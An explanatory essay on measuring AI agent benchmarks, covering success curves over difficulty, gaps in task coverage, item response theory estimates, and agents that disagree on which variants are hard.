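On a suite with six easy variants, two medium and two hard, A would score 68% and B 58%. With two easy, two medium and six hard, A would score 32% and B 42%. The same two agents swap ranks because the mix of variants changed. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a benchmark score is an average over an agent's success curve, weighted by where the tasks lie on the difficulty scale.

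Publishing the curve lets readers apply the mix they care about. A single point on it is not enough. For example, if difficulty were measured in human time, METR's 50% time horizon would be the same for A and B, because both succeed half the time on the medium variants. The curve also needs a measure of spread at each level, such as the standard deviation between variants, because the average for a level doesn't show whether there are variants that an agent never solves.

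A curve can't show a model's progress at difficulties where the suite has no tasks. Sun and colleagues found that in a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 questions, the five largest gaps between neighbouring difficulties covered half of the difficulty range. In CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 reproduction tasks, the five largest gaps covered 36%. A model could improve a lot within one of these gaps without gaining a point.

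They filled such gaps by having a language model rewrite existing questions. They tested each new version on models of known ability and kept the one closest to the missing difficulty, once experts had checked it. Adding three questions per benchmark reduced the total size of the three largest gaps by a third on average. The method would need far more computing for research tasks, where a single test can take a day to run.

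### Estimating difficulty from results

Evaluators often set difficulty levels by design, for example by removing more code, but the intended order can be wrong. In InnovatorBench, for instance, a hint that gave away the solution lowered the agent's average score. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the results instead. Its simplest version gives each agent an ability a and each variant a difficulty d, and assumes that

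chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

An agent succeeds half the time on a variant whose difficulty equals its ability. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 12% of the time if its ability is two units below. DiscoBench's Elo ratings use the same kind of curve, with an opponent in place of the variant. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most likely.

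The method helps most when agents have attempted different variants. Suppose strong agents with an ability of 2 solve variant X half the time, and weak agents with an ability of 0 solve variant Y half the time. The failure rates are the same, but the model puts X at difficulty 2 and Y at difficulty 0. The two groups must have some variants or agents in common, or their scales can't be compared.

When every agent attempts every variant equally often, estimated abilities rank the agents in the same order as success rates do. *CWE-bench* (2026) reports this for 250 computer security tasks with four attempts each. Estimating abilities was still useful there because it put agents and tasks on a common scale. On that scale, 66 tasks were above the strongest agent's ability, so the benchmark still had room to measure better agents.

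*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that estimated difficulty can reflect how strict the grading is, whether the task is feasible and how familiar it is, as well as the work itself. A variant whose solution has leaked will look easy, and one with a broken scoring script will look very hard. Evaluators can check these estimates against human working times. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) cites a finding that estimated difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. A low estimated difficulty for a variant that takes an expert a week is therefore a reason to look for leaks.

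The estimates also need results from many agents. Sun and colleagues used 12 models of widely different strength for most of their benchmarks, with up to 32 attempts per question. Goldie and colleagues tested three models on DiscoBench, which is too few to show much about how difficult the tasks are for other agents.

An evaluator who can't run the whole suite might use the estimates to select the most informative variants. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) found that selecting only for informativeness tends to pick tasks that are too hard and too similar. Its solution is to choose informative tasks from each difficulty band, which also preserves the curve.

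### When agents find different variants hard

The simple model assumes that every agent finds the same variants hard. Agents A and B break this assumption, because A is better on easy variants and B is better on hard ones. With equal numbers of variants at each level, the model would give both agents the same ability. It would then predict that each solves 82.5% of the easy variants and 17.5% of the hard ones, which is wrong for both.

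Such disagreements are common. In the results that Hardy and colleagues analysed, the models' overall abilities had a standard deviation of 0.78 on the scale used above, while the additional advantages or disadvantages of individual models on particular tasks had a standard deviation of 0.88. Overall ability is therefore a poor guide to which of two models will do better on a given task. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two models built on the same base that scored 64.97% and 64.85% on a set of reasoning puzzles but succeeded on different items. The paper places models and items on a map, where a model does better on nearby items than its overall ability would predict.

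A change meant to preserve difficulty can also affect some questions more than others. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translations of the same school mathematics questions. On average, nearly half of the questions were significantly easier or harder in another language than in English, even after allowing for the overall difference between the languages.

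Some apparent disagreement between agents is due to chance. If two agents each have a 50% chance of succeeding on every variant and each runs once, their results will differ on half of the variants on average. Repeated runs can show whether a difference is stable, which is a reason to run them even when they barely improve the estimate of the average score.

If a difference persists, the evaluator can look for what the variants that show it have in common. One agent may do better only where the original code is public, which would suggest familiarity with that code, or only where experiments finish quickly, which would suggest poor planning on longer ones. In either case, separate scores for the two groups of variants would be more useful than an average, and the evaluator could test the explanation on new variants of both kinds.
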